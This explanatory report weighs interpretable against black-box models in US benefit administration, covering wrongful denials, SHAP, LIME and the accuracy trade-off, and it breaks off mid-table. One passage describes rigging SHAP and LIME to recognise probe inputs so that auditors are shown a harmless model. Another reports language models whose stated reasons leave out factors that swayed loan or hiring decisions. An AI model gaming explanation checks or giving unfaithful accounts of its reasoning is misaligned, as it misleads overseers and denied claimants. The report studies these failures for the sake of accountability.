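# Explainable and black-box models in public benefit administration: accuracy, wrongful denials and human oversight

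## What do these systems decide, and who needs an explanation?

Government agencies use software to help decide who receives public benefits such as food assistance, health coverage and unemployment pay, how much each person gets, and whose claim needs a closer look. Some of this software applies rules that officials wrote, and some estimates risks from past cases. In the last few years agencies have added language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read documents and answer questions about the rules.

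An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, as with a short scoring table or a small decision tree. A black-box model is one that people can't follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. The choice between them can affect accuracy and whether anyone can catch a wrongful denial. A wrongful denial is the refusal, cut or termination of a benefit to which the claimant (the person applying for or receiving it) was entitled.

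### The four main uses

Deciding eligibility means checking a claimant's circumstances against a program's criteria. The largest American example outside health care is the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps), which paid $95.8 billion to 42.4 million people in fiscal year 2025. Under SNAP's basic test, a household's gross income must be below 130% of the federal poverty line, although most states have raised that limit, some to 200% (Corinth, 2026, *Paying for Payment Errors*). An eligibility system is software that applies such criteria.

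The same facts also help determine the amount of a benefit. A SNAP household of four can receive at most $994 a month in fiscal year 2026. Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, provides home care by the hour, and some states have used algorithms to ration those hours. *Public Benefits*, from the research and advocacy group Upturn, concludes that algorithms controlling access to home care work as political and budgetary tools and were not designed to meet people's needs. If that is right, a claimant who asks why her hours fell could receive an accurate explanation of the formula and still not learn that the reason was budgetary.

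Agencies also score claims to choose which ones staff should investigate or review. A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely some outcome is, such as a payment error or fraud. Staff can read only so many files, so in practice agencies use the scores to rank them. *Explainable machine learning for public policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about lead hazards in homes. If 5% of homes have a hazard, and 30% of the homes that a model picks have one, inspectors find hazards six times as often as they would by picking homes at random, but 70% of the homes they visit have none. In benefit administration, a person whose claim is wrongly picked may lose payments during the review.

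It matters whether a score measures the risk of payment error or the risk of fraud. In March 2026 David Knezek, the chief operating officer of Michigan's health and human services department, told state senators that a new AI tool would pick out the cases most likely to produce a payment error, and also the ones "most likely for fraud", according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Blake points out in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that payment errors are largely unintentional, and a staff member who believes that a flag means fraud will read the file differently.

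The remaining use is profiling jobseekers. An employment service estimates each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment and uses the score to decide who gets a place on a training or support program. Although this involves no accusation against the jobseeker, a bad estimate can deprive someone of a place, and that person may never find out that a model was involved.

### Language models and the state of adoption in 2026

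Agencies first used language models for peripheral tasks. The American Public Human Services Association's *AI-Powered SNAP Modernization* (August 2025) described SNAP agencies exploring lower-risk tools for their own staff. By mid-2026, states were also introducing tools for the public. Route Fifty's *States are moving fast on AI. Now, we must measure what matters* (2026) reported that Maryland had partnered with the AI company Anthropic on an agent that helps residents through online benefit applications, and that Pennsylvania was expanding a tool that checks whether uploaded documents are legible. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reported that New Hampshire was working with Google's Gemini model on the first steps of an unemployment claim.

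Six states (Arkansas, California, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico and Oklahoma) told the health policy organization KFF that they were using AI to help implement Medicaid's new work requirements, which take effect in January 2027. New Mexico intends to use AI tools to help verify pay stubs, volunteer timesheets and class schedules, and to help find people who are exempt, according to Kiowa County Press' *New Mexico one of handful of states using AI*.

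States' use of AI was still patchy. Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026), published in April by a nonprofit that works on government technology, graded the 50 states and Washington, D.C. on a four-step scale. Nearly every state had launched some kind of AI pilot, but 26 of the 51 got the lowest grade, "early", for putting AI into regular operation, and none got the highest, "advanced". Twenty-nine were graded "early" for measuring whether the AI did any good. The grades are coarse because they rest mostly on public documents and cover more than benefits, but the gap between using AI and measuring its results is wide. Florida got the lowest grade in every category, but its lawmakers still put an AI check of SNAP eligibility into the 2027 budget.

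Michigan offers one of the more detailed public accounts of a working system. Its tool reads SNAP cases before benefits are paid. Knezek said in Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) that the tool had done 17,500 case reads in three months and had caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors in about 1,500 of them, or roughly $100 a case. These figures don't show how many flags were right, or whether entitled households lost money or time because of wrong ones. The department told Michigan Advance that its eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision and that the tool runs on Google's Vertex AI. That platform hosts both generative models and other kinds of machine learning, so it is unclear from this which kind of model reads the files.

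### Written rules, learned models and the two causes of opacity

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, distinguish systems that run on manually encoded rules from systems that learn patterns from historical data. The SNAP income test is a manually encoded rule, so anyone who can read the code can compare it with the law, and any difference is an error in the code.

A learned model has no such text behind it. A developer supplies past cases with known outcomes, and a training procedure finds the combination of inputs that best predicts those outcomes. The model can be wrong because the past cases were unusual. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues give the example of an employment office whose records cover people who had already been through support programs, in a labor market that has since changed. A model trained on those records may mistake the effect of the programs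 for the person's own prospects. Amarasinghe and colleagues recount the same mistake in medicine, where a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as at low risk of death because it had no information that hospitals routinely gave them more intensive care. Developers found the fault by examining what the model had learned.

A learned model can be easier to understand than a rule-based system. A six-line scoring table is a learned model if its points came from data, while a rule engine may contain thousands of rules whose interactions no employee has ever traced.

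Technical complexity and secrecy both make systems opaque, but they need different remedies. Axios reports that AI developers often do not have to explain how their products work because they can treat the details as proprietary. The ACLU of Michigan (2026), a civil liberties group, had to file a public records request to learn how Michigan checks that its tool works. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who sued over Arkansas's home-care algorithm, told Axios that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked mechanically. He eventually worked it out himself, so the algorithm was not too complex for people to understand. It had been a black box because nobody who understood it had passed on that knowledge.

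Publishing the model would end the secrecy but do little about the complexity, since a claimant gains nothing from a file of several billion numbers. A simpler model, or a post-hoc explanation (an account of a black-box model's output that a separate method produces afterwards), addresses complexity, but it helps a claimant only if the agency or its vendor discloses it.

### Two kinds of error, and who bears them

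An agency can deny benefits to someone who is entitled to them or pay someone who is not. Claimants who are wrongly denied immediately go without meals or care. According to Axios, they can go months without compensation even if they regain eligibility. Taxpayers cover the cost of wrongful payments, and claimants may too if the agency later demands the money back.

Official statistics measure the second error much more closely. SNAP's payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments to enrolled households, divided by total benefits paid. It excludes errors of $58 or less for eligible households. USDA (2026), the federal department that runs the program, put the national rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion. Most of that was overpayment, at 9.28% of benefit dollars compared with 1.33% for underpayment, according to CBPP's *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s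 Harm to Low-Income Families*.

The payment error rate does not count wrongful refusals. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, stress this omission because the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 ties states' SNAP costs to the rate. From October 2027, most states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5, 10 or 15% of their SNAP benefits, which the federal government used to cover in full. Michigan's department cited the new law as a reason for its AI tool.

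Corinth shows that enrolling an eligible household lowers a state's error rate whenever the expected error, as a share of that household's benefit, is smaller than the current rate. The formula therefore rewards only some refusals. Suppose a state has a 10% error rate and a household is due $400 a month. Enrolling the household lowers the rate if the agency expects to get its benefit wrong by $20 (5%), but raises it if the expected error is $80 (20%). Underpaying an enrolled household also raises the rate more than overpaying it by the same amount, because an underpayment shrinks the denominator. As a result, the risk of wrongful refusal falls on eligible people whose circumstances are hard to verify, such as workers with irregular hours.

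It is unclear whether states have acted on this incentive. The number of SNAP households fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, but Corinth found no sign that states under stronger pressure to cut errors had larger declines. A comparison between states cannot rule out an effect common to all states.

The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, a separate federal measure, reports that 44.5% of denials, terminations and suspensions in fiscal year 2023 were faulty. That figure includes late or unclear notices, so it is not a rate of wrongful denial. The decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases, which is closer to such a rate, though an agency can presumably give a wrong ground for refusing someone who was ineligible anyway. Even so, 17% is a poor record, and the agencies now buying AI were making these errors before Michigan's tool and the others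 that followed the 2025 law.

### Five people and one claim

Amarasinghe and colleagues, drawing on more than 100 projects with governments and nonprofits, name four groups who deal with a public-sector model: the people who build it, the officials who approve or audit it, the staff who act on its output, and the people it affects. If claimants can appeal a benefit decision, judges are a fifth group. Amarasinghe and colleagues also complain that researchers mostly design explanation methods without a particular user in mind and test them on stand-ins.

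Suppose Ruth has three children and a warehouse job that pays $1,500 every two weeks, which is $3,250 a month over 26 pay periods a year. Her state's monthly income limit for a household of four is $3,500, so she qualifies. When she uploads a pay stub, a language model at the agency extracts the amount correctly but records it as weekly pay, which raises her monthly income on file to $6,500. A rule engine compares $6,500 with the $3,500 limit and marks her as ineligible. A risk model gives her a high score because the income she stated and the income on file don't match.

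The developer's part came months earlier, in testing, when developers check whether the model relies on something it shouldn't. One common fault is leakage, where the training records contain information that arrived only after the decision, such as the result of an investigation. The model then performs badly in use despite excellent test results. A list of the inputs that carry the most weight can reveal this. It would not have revealed Ruth's problem, which lies in how the system read a document. To find that, the developer needed a test set with enough two-weekly pay stubs.

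Next the file reaches a caseworker at the agency, who has to decide whether to follow the system's output in this case. SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features, would probably put the income mismatch at the top of its list. That is a true account of the risk score. It does not show which of the two incomes is wrong, and a hurried caseworker at the agency could take the mismatch as evidence that Ruth hid her earnings. The pay stub would settle the matter, if the caseworker opens it. (An employment counselor with a jobseeker's score has a further question, which is what kind of help to offer.)

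After the agency's caseworker refuses her claim, Ruth gets a letter. She wants to know why she was refused and what she can dispute or change. Amarasinghe and colleagues treat disputing a decision and getting a better one next time as separate goals, and an explanation suited to the second may not help Ruth with the first. A counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to differ for the output to change, might tell her that she would have qualified with a monthly income below $3,500, but her income is already below that. She needs to know that the agency used a figure of $6,500. With that figure, Ruth or a caseworker at a charity could find the mistake in a minute.

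If Ruth appeals, a judge asks whether the agency had a lawful ground for refusing her claim and evidence to support it. To answer that, the judge needs a record of how the agency got from her documents to the refusal, not general statements about how the model behaves. Michigan's earlier automated unemployment system provided no such record. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told Michigan Advance that claimants could get a human to look at their case only by appealing, and that this review was meaningless because nobody could explain the system's determinations.

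An auditor needs to know how often this happens and to whom, which an explanation of a single decision cannot show. To find out, the auditor needs many refused claims, with the original documents, and a reason to sort them by how often people are paid. The audit behind the payment error rate would never find Ruth's case, because it samples only households that receive SNAP, but the separate federal review of denials might. Amanda Renteria, Code for America's chief executive, told Axios that agencies should also watch for sharp drops in eligibility, which can signal that an AI system needs correcting. A single misread pay stub would not cause a noticeable drop, though one would probably appear if the system misread every two-weekly pay stub in the state.

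## How do interpretable models and added explanations work?

A person can check an interpretable model by hand. For a black-box model, developers add a post-hoc explanation, usually by changing the inputs and seeing how the output changes. To illustrate both, suppose a model estimates the risk that a SNAP claim contains a payment error. It uses two features: whether the claimant changed jobs in the past three months (A) and whether the income she stated differs from the income on file (B). The risk is 10% with neither feature, 20% with A alone, 30% with B alone and 60% with both. Staff review every claim with a risk above 40%.

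### Models that people can read

A points-based scoring table assigns a whole number of points to each of a few facts and adds them up. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reproduces one for sleep apnea. It gives 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 for at least 40, and −6 for being female. Anyone who scores more than 1 may need a diagnostic test. A 65-year-old woman with hypertension and an index of 32 scores 4, and she can see that without the hypertension she would score 0. A table for payment errors could give 1 point for fact A and 2 for fact B, with a key that converts totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 into risks of 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%.

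A computer chooses the points from past cases by searching for the table that minimizes the average prediction error plus a penalty for each line. A larger penalty gives a shorter table. Fitting an ordinary statistical model and rounding its weights is faster but can lose important information. In an example from Rudin and colleagues, weights of 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30, 0.25 and so on round to 5, 6, 0, 0, 0, which removes all the small factors even though together they may have mattered a good deal. Searching directly for the best whole numbers avoids this but takes longer, up to an hour in 2021 for thousands of cases and tens of variables.

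A small decision tree is a series of questions. In the example, the first question would be whether the two incomes differ, and the second whether the claimant recently changed jobs. Each of the four possible paths would end in a risk estimate. Trees work well when facts matter mainly in combination. Software usually builds a tree by choosing the best question at each step without revising earlier choices, which can make the tree larger and less accurate than necessary. On a standard test problem, Rudin and colleagues compare a tree built this way, with 16 endpoints and 69% accuracy on new cases, with an optimized tree that has 9 endpoints and 73% accuracy. If an agency tries one tree and finds it inaccurate, the cause may therefore be the software that built it rather than a limitation of decision trees.

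People also misread trees. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues asked users to name the most important feature in a tree, and many chose the one at the top. But the payment-error tree could begin with either question and give the same four risks, so a question's position doesn't show how much it matters.

Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. The sum is in log-odds:

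log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the risk, the x's are the features and the b's are the weights. Each feature multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. With neither feature, the odds of an error are 1 to 9. Feature A raises them to 1 to 4, a factor of 2.25, and B raises them to 3 to 7, a factor of about 3.86. Multiplying the starting odds by both factors gives a risk of 49%, not 60%. To reach 60%, the model needs another term for the combination of A and B, and in ordinary logistic regression someone has to think to add it. The weights are also harder to read than points, because a factor's effect on the risk depends on the starting risk. A factor of 2.25 raises a 10% risk to 20% and a 60% risk to 77%.

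An additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so that a feature's effect can rise, level off or reverse. The best-known recent version is the explainable boosting machine, which Amsterdam later used to score welfare applications. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, write it as:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is the curve for one feature, each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features, and g converts between a probability and the scale on which the model adds. During training, the software makes a small correction using the first feature alone, then another using the second, and cycles through the features many times. The corrections are so small that the order of the features hardly matters. Each feature's curve is the sum of its corrections. To score a claim, the computer looks up the claimant's value on each curve and adds the results. The software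 also finds useful pairs automatically, so it could pick up the extra risk from A and B together that the simple logistic regression missed.

An explainable boosting machine adds up contributions to make a prediction and reports those same numbers as its explanation, so *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls its explanations of individual predictions exact. An exact explanation can still be hard to take in. A caseworker can check a six-line table during a phone call, but not thirty curves and a dozen feature pairs. Any of these models stops being interpretable in practice if it grows large enough.

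### SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations

Now suppose the four risks come from a black-box model, which the agency can run but not read. A claim with both features has a risk of 60%. How much of that risk is due to A and how much to B?

SHAP calculates how much each feature contributes to the predicted risk, using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It starts from a baseline, adds the features one at a time and measures how much the risk changes at each step. The size of each change depends on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order.

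| Order in which the features enter | Rise due to A | Rise due to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 points (10% to 20%) | 40 points (20% to 60%) |
| B, then A | 30 points (30% to 60%) | 20 points (10% to 30%) |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 points | 30 points |

For any number of features, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give a formula that amounts to this:

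φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the full set of features, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, both fractions are one half.

Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP is the only way of adding up contributions that meets three conditions. The contributions must sum to the model's output, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much as before. This makes SHAP a principled way to divide credit, but the shares are still averages, so a feature's share can differ from the effect of removing it. A's share is 20 points, but removing A would lower the risk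 by 30 points, from 60% to 30%.

The calculation also grows quickly. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so the software usually approximates the result. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the general-purpose approximations assume the features are independent of one another and the model is linear. Features in benefit data often depend on one another, and black-box models are usually not linear.

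LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, builds a simple model that imitates the black box around a single case. It creates many altered copies of the case, runs them through the black box and gives more weight to the copies that resemble the original. It then fits a short linear formula g to the black box's outputs f by minimizing:

Σ (closeness of the copy) × (f − g)²

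The weights in g are the explanation. In the payment-error example, if LIME treated all four combinations as equally close, it would give 20 points to A and 30 to B, just as SHAP does. If it almost ignored the combination furthest from the claim, the one with neither feature, it would give nearly 30 to A and nearly 40 to B. The risk does fall by 30 points when only A is removed and by 40 when only B is removed. But the formula would then predict a risk of about −10% for a claim with neither feature. LIME is meant to be accurate only near the case it explains, and the user has to decide what counts as near.

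A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result, without listing each factor's contribution. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use the example of a loan applicant who earns £30,000 and would have been accepted with £45,000. An agency can give such an explanation without revealing how the model works, which is one reason they recommend it. They look for the smallest sufficient change, but note that several changes may work and that the smallest is not always the most helpful. For the benefit claim, removing A would lower the risk to 30% and removing B would lower it to 20%. Either change would keep the claim below the 40% threshold and avoid review, so both are equally useful to the claimant, even though SHAP ranks B above A.

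Neither the Shapley values nor the counterfactuals show whether A and B were recorded correctly. If a misread pay stub had created the income mismatch, as in Ruth's case, SHAP would still give B 30 points. A scoring table wouldn't detect the misreading either, but it would show the claimant every fact that counted. Rudin and colleagues note that COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending, can require more than 130 inputs, and that typing errors in them have affected people's scores. Five inputs leave fewer places for an error and take less time to check.

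### Why a post-hoc explanation can mislead

Rudin and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations that approximate a black-box model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it, and that a user who sees a strange explanation can't tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault. They again use COMPAS as their example. Reporters at ProPublica built an approximation of the score in which race was an important variable, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race beyond what age and criminal history could account for. Rudin and colleagues reply that a variable can matter in an approximation without mattering in the original. They claim only that this method couldn't establish racial bias in COMPAS, and they don't rule out that such bias exists.

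When features are correlated, valid Shapley calculations can divide the same prediction among them differently. Suppose the income on file is always out of date after a job change, and half of all claims have both A and B while the other half have neither. The average risk is then 35%. SHAP software normally starts from such an average, which leaves 25 points to divide for a claim at 60%. One version of the method takes the correlation into account and gives each feature 12.5 points, because the presence of A implies the presence of B. Another treats the features as independent, runs the model on claims with a job change but no income mismatch (which don't exist in this caseload) and gives 10 points to A and 15 to B. The first version can even give points to a feature that the model doesn't use, because it is correlated with one that the model does use. This could mislead an auditor looking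 for discrimination by nationality. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) listed dependent features and causal interpretation among the field's unsolved problems.

Another weakness of LIME is its random sampling, which means two runs on the same claim can give different results. It isn't settled whether LIME or SHAP is more stable. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable in a test on synthetic data, while *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, the least robust of three methods that included LIME.

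Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-one had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted toward the denial under one explanation and against it under another. Krishna and colleagues then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or didn't know what to do. A caseworker at a benefits agency is unlikely to settle such conflicts if specialists can't.

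Some of this disagreement is harmless. In the payment-error example, SHAP gives 20 and 30 points and LIME gives 30 and 40 because the two methods measure different things, and both are correct. A conflict over whether a feature raises or lowers the risk is far more serious, since a claimant might act on the explanation.

A vendor can also deceive on purpose. Krishna and colleagues cite experiments showing that LIME and SHAP can be manipulated. They are vulnerable because they test the model with artificial cases, many of which don't look like real claims. A vendor could add a component that recognizes the artificial cases and sends them to a harmless model, while real claimants get a score that depends on, say, their nationality. The explanation would then describe the harmless model. Counterfactual explanations can mislead without any technical trick, because several can be true and whoever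 chooses among them can leave out the embarrassing one.

Defenders of post-hoc methods reply that an imperfect explanation can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it got 94% of the test messages right. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. This problem could not be seen from the accuracy figure alone. Ribeiro and colleagues add that LIME's fit to the black box can be measured around each case and shown to the user.

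*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as one signal to use alongside other checks, and proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more often. That would spare users some confusion, but two methods with the same flaw can agree and both be wrong. The case for using explanations this way is strongest for developers, who can run further tests when an explanation looks suspicious, while a claimant who gets an explanation in a letter can't run the model again.

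Rudin and colleagues would avoid the problem by using an interpretable model for any high-stakes decision where one is possible. The next section discusses whether this reduces accuracy. Their argument is most straightforward when the data already come as a table of meaningful facts. A scoring table can't extract facts from a pay stub, so agencies are turning to language models for that task.

### A language model's stated reasons

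Staff can ask a language model why it gave an answer, and it will produce a fluent explanation. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached the answer, and plausible if it merely sounds reasonable. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) stresses that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A model generates its explanation like any other output, by producing likely text piece by piece, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation matches the computation behind the answer. Many newer models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can affect the answer but omit other factors that also affected it.

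Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for such omissions in seven language models that made hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They changed one detail of an application, then checked whether the decision changed and whether the model's reasoning used that detail as a justification. For loans, they used 2,500 synthetic applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants with a majority religion. Where the decision flipped, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair of applications with the same debt figures, it called the debts too high in one and acceptable in the other.

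Arcuschin and colleagues also found that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, approved applications 4.8 percentage points more often when they suggested good English and 4.4 points more often when their tone was formal, mostly without mentioning either factor. A benefit claimant writing in a second language could similarly be denied because of her English but told that the reason was her income. The effects are small, and the researchers warn that some of their edits may have changed more than the intended detail. Models also differ in how much they disclose. In hiring decisions, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

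The best evidence in favor of stated reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a person with certain characteristics earned more than $50,000 a year, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other models then had to predict its answer when one or two of those characteristics were different, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

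(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for instance, the score is 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some access to their own decision criteria. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 let four men die in an imagined traffic accident, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening, but it did intervene when the men and women changed places.

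These findings are compatible with those of Arcuschin and colleagues. An explanation can include the main factors, and so improve predictions, while omitting one that changes a few percent of decisions. Such an explanation can give an agency a rough idea of how its model behaves, but it is no use to a claimant whose decision depended on the omitted factor.

Benefit refusals often rest on something missing, such as proof of address. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested reasons of this kind. Small open models answered factual questions by choosing among candidates with short profiles, then said what was missing from the profile of one they had rejected. In about 32% of the rejections that named a specific fact, the supposedly missing fact was in the profile. Where it really was missing, Rastogi added a sentence that supplied it and asked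 again. In one run this changed the choice more often than an irrelevant sentence did, as it should if the reason was genuine, but two other runs showed no clear effect. These models are far weaker than the best current ones, so the 32% is not an estimate of a benefits agency's error rate. An agency could easily adapt the test by supplying the missing document and checking whether the decision changes.

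Larger models may explain their own answers better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change, and found that the success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues saw a similar trend in two families of open models but no clear trend among proprietary models. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

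No test can settle whether an explanation is faithful, because researchers can't directly observe the reasoning it is supposed to match. They rely on indirect measures, whose results can differ between tasks and models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis from November, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that the same model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice. This matters for appeals, because if the agency asked its model months later why it had recorded Ruth's pay as weekly, the model would generate new text, not the record a judge needs. A log made at the time could supply that record if it included the amount and pay period the model extracted and the line of the pay stub they came from.

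## How much accuracy does an interpretable model give up?

Researchers disagree about whether interpretable models are less accurate than complex ones. Leo Breiman, the statistician behind random forests (black-box models that combine many decision trees), wrote in 2001 that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". If he was right, an agency that insists on a short scoring table will make more mistakes, some of which will harm claimants. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argued that the difference in accuracy is often insignificant when the data are a table of meaningful facts, as most benefit records are.

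Her experience supports this. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid from messy records, some from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading the models, finding errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and retraining. She also reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 inputs.

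These examples come from a researcher who builds interpretable models, so they don't show how often such models match the accuracy of black-box models. Published comparisons can also err the other way, by overstating the advantage of black-box models. Rudin notes that journals and conferences often reject papers that report small gains, which encourages researchers to pick favorable datasets and to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals.

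### Why a simple model may do as well

The payment-error example from the previous section shows why making a model more complex can stop improving its accuracy. The two features, a recent job change and an income mismatch, gave four types of claim with error risks of 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. Suppose these types are equally common and the agency has to predict which claims contain an error. It does best by predicting an error only when both features are present. It will be right for 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the four types, or 75% overall.

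No model that uses only these two features can be more than 75% accurate, because claims with identical entries turn out differently. Statisticians call this unpredictable variation noise. A one-line rule reaches 75%, and a neural network could do no better. Many scoring tables would also reach 75%. For example, a table that gives 1 point for the job change and 2 for the mismatch, with a cutoff of 3, makes the same predictions as one that gives 1 point for each, with a cutoff of 2.

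Breiman called the existence of many different models with about the same error rate the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. For a class of models F and a small tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is:

{ f in F : error(f) ≤ lowest error in F + ε }

Rudin argues that if many models are nearly as accurate as the best one, and they differ enough from one another, at least one of them is probably interpretable.

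Noise in the data helps make the Rashomon set large. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, studied the Rashomon ratio, the fraction of models in a class that belong to this set. They showed that noisier data lead to higher ratios because of how people train models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes the mechanism. Noise makes a model's error vary more from one sample of cases to the next. Complex models then do worse on new cases because they have learned chance patterns in their training sample. Developers notice this and move to a simpler class of models, where a larger fraction come close to the best.

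*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues that a large Rashomon set guarantees that a simpler accurate model exists, but only "under suitable assumptions". The argument treats every possible model as a point, with models that make similar predictions close together. A large Rashomon set can contain whole neighborhoods of good models. If simple models are spread densely enough that every neighborhood contains one, some simple models must be good.

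These assumptions can fail. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) assumes that the data are noisy enough and that a simple class of models can approximate the complex one well. A straight line can't fit a risk that rises with age and then levels off, however noisy the data. Rudin therefore considers ordinary linear models and decision trees built one question at a time too simple for many problems. She expects additive models and optimized trees to suffice for most noisy problems. Even when a good simple model exists, a computer may have trouble finding it, and a mathematically simple formula can still mean nothing to a caseworker.

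The argument also applies far better to some benefit tasks than to others. How long a jobseeker will stay unemployed is a noisy outcome because it depends on chance events that no record contains, while the question of whether a pay stub covers one week or two has a definite answer. Rudin says that complex neural networks dominate image and language tasks because those tasks have little noise, and reading Ruth's pay stub is a task of that kind. Comparing her correct income with the legal limit requires no prediction, and a written rule can do it perfectly.

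Models with equal accuracy can make mistakes about different people. Semenova and colleagues measure how much the good models disagree and give reasons to expect more disagreement when the data are noisier. An agency could replace one model with an equally accurate one and send a different group of claimants for review. The Rashomon effect lets the agency choose a readable model, but it also means that what happens to a claimant may depend on an arbitrary choice among equally good models.

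### A test on two policy problems

Bell and colleagues tested the supposed trade-off in 2022, measuring both accuracy and how well people understood the models. One dataset covered 1,044 Portuguese students, and the task was to predict who would fail the final year so that a school could offer tutoring. The other covered 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, and the task was to predict which houses would sell for at least $645,000 so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect.

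One study assumed that a school could tutor only 25% of its students and that assessors could inspect only 25% of houses. Overall accuracy is a poor guide under such limits because it counts every correct prediction equally, including those that lead to no action. Precision at k% is the share of hits among the k% of cases that the model ranks highest. If an agency has 10,000 claims and can review 2,500, precision at 25% is the share of those 2,500 reviews that find what the agency was looking for.

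Bell and colleagues trained eight classifiers: three black-box models, four interpretable ones and a baseline. XGBoost builds many trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and extra trees is a variant of the random forest. Ridge and lasso are forms of linear regression that keep the weights small.

| Model | Education: accuracy | Education: precision at 25% | Housing: accuracy | Housing: precision at 25% |
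|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (black box) | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Extra trees (black box) | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
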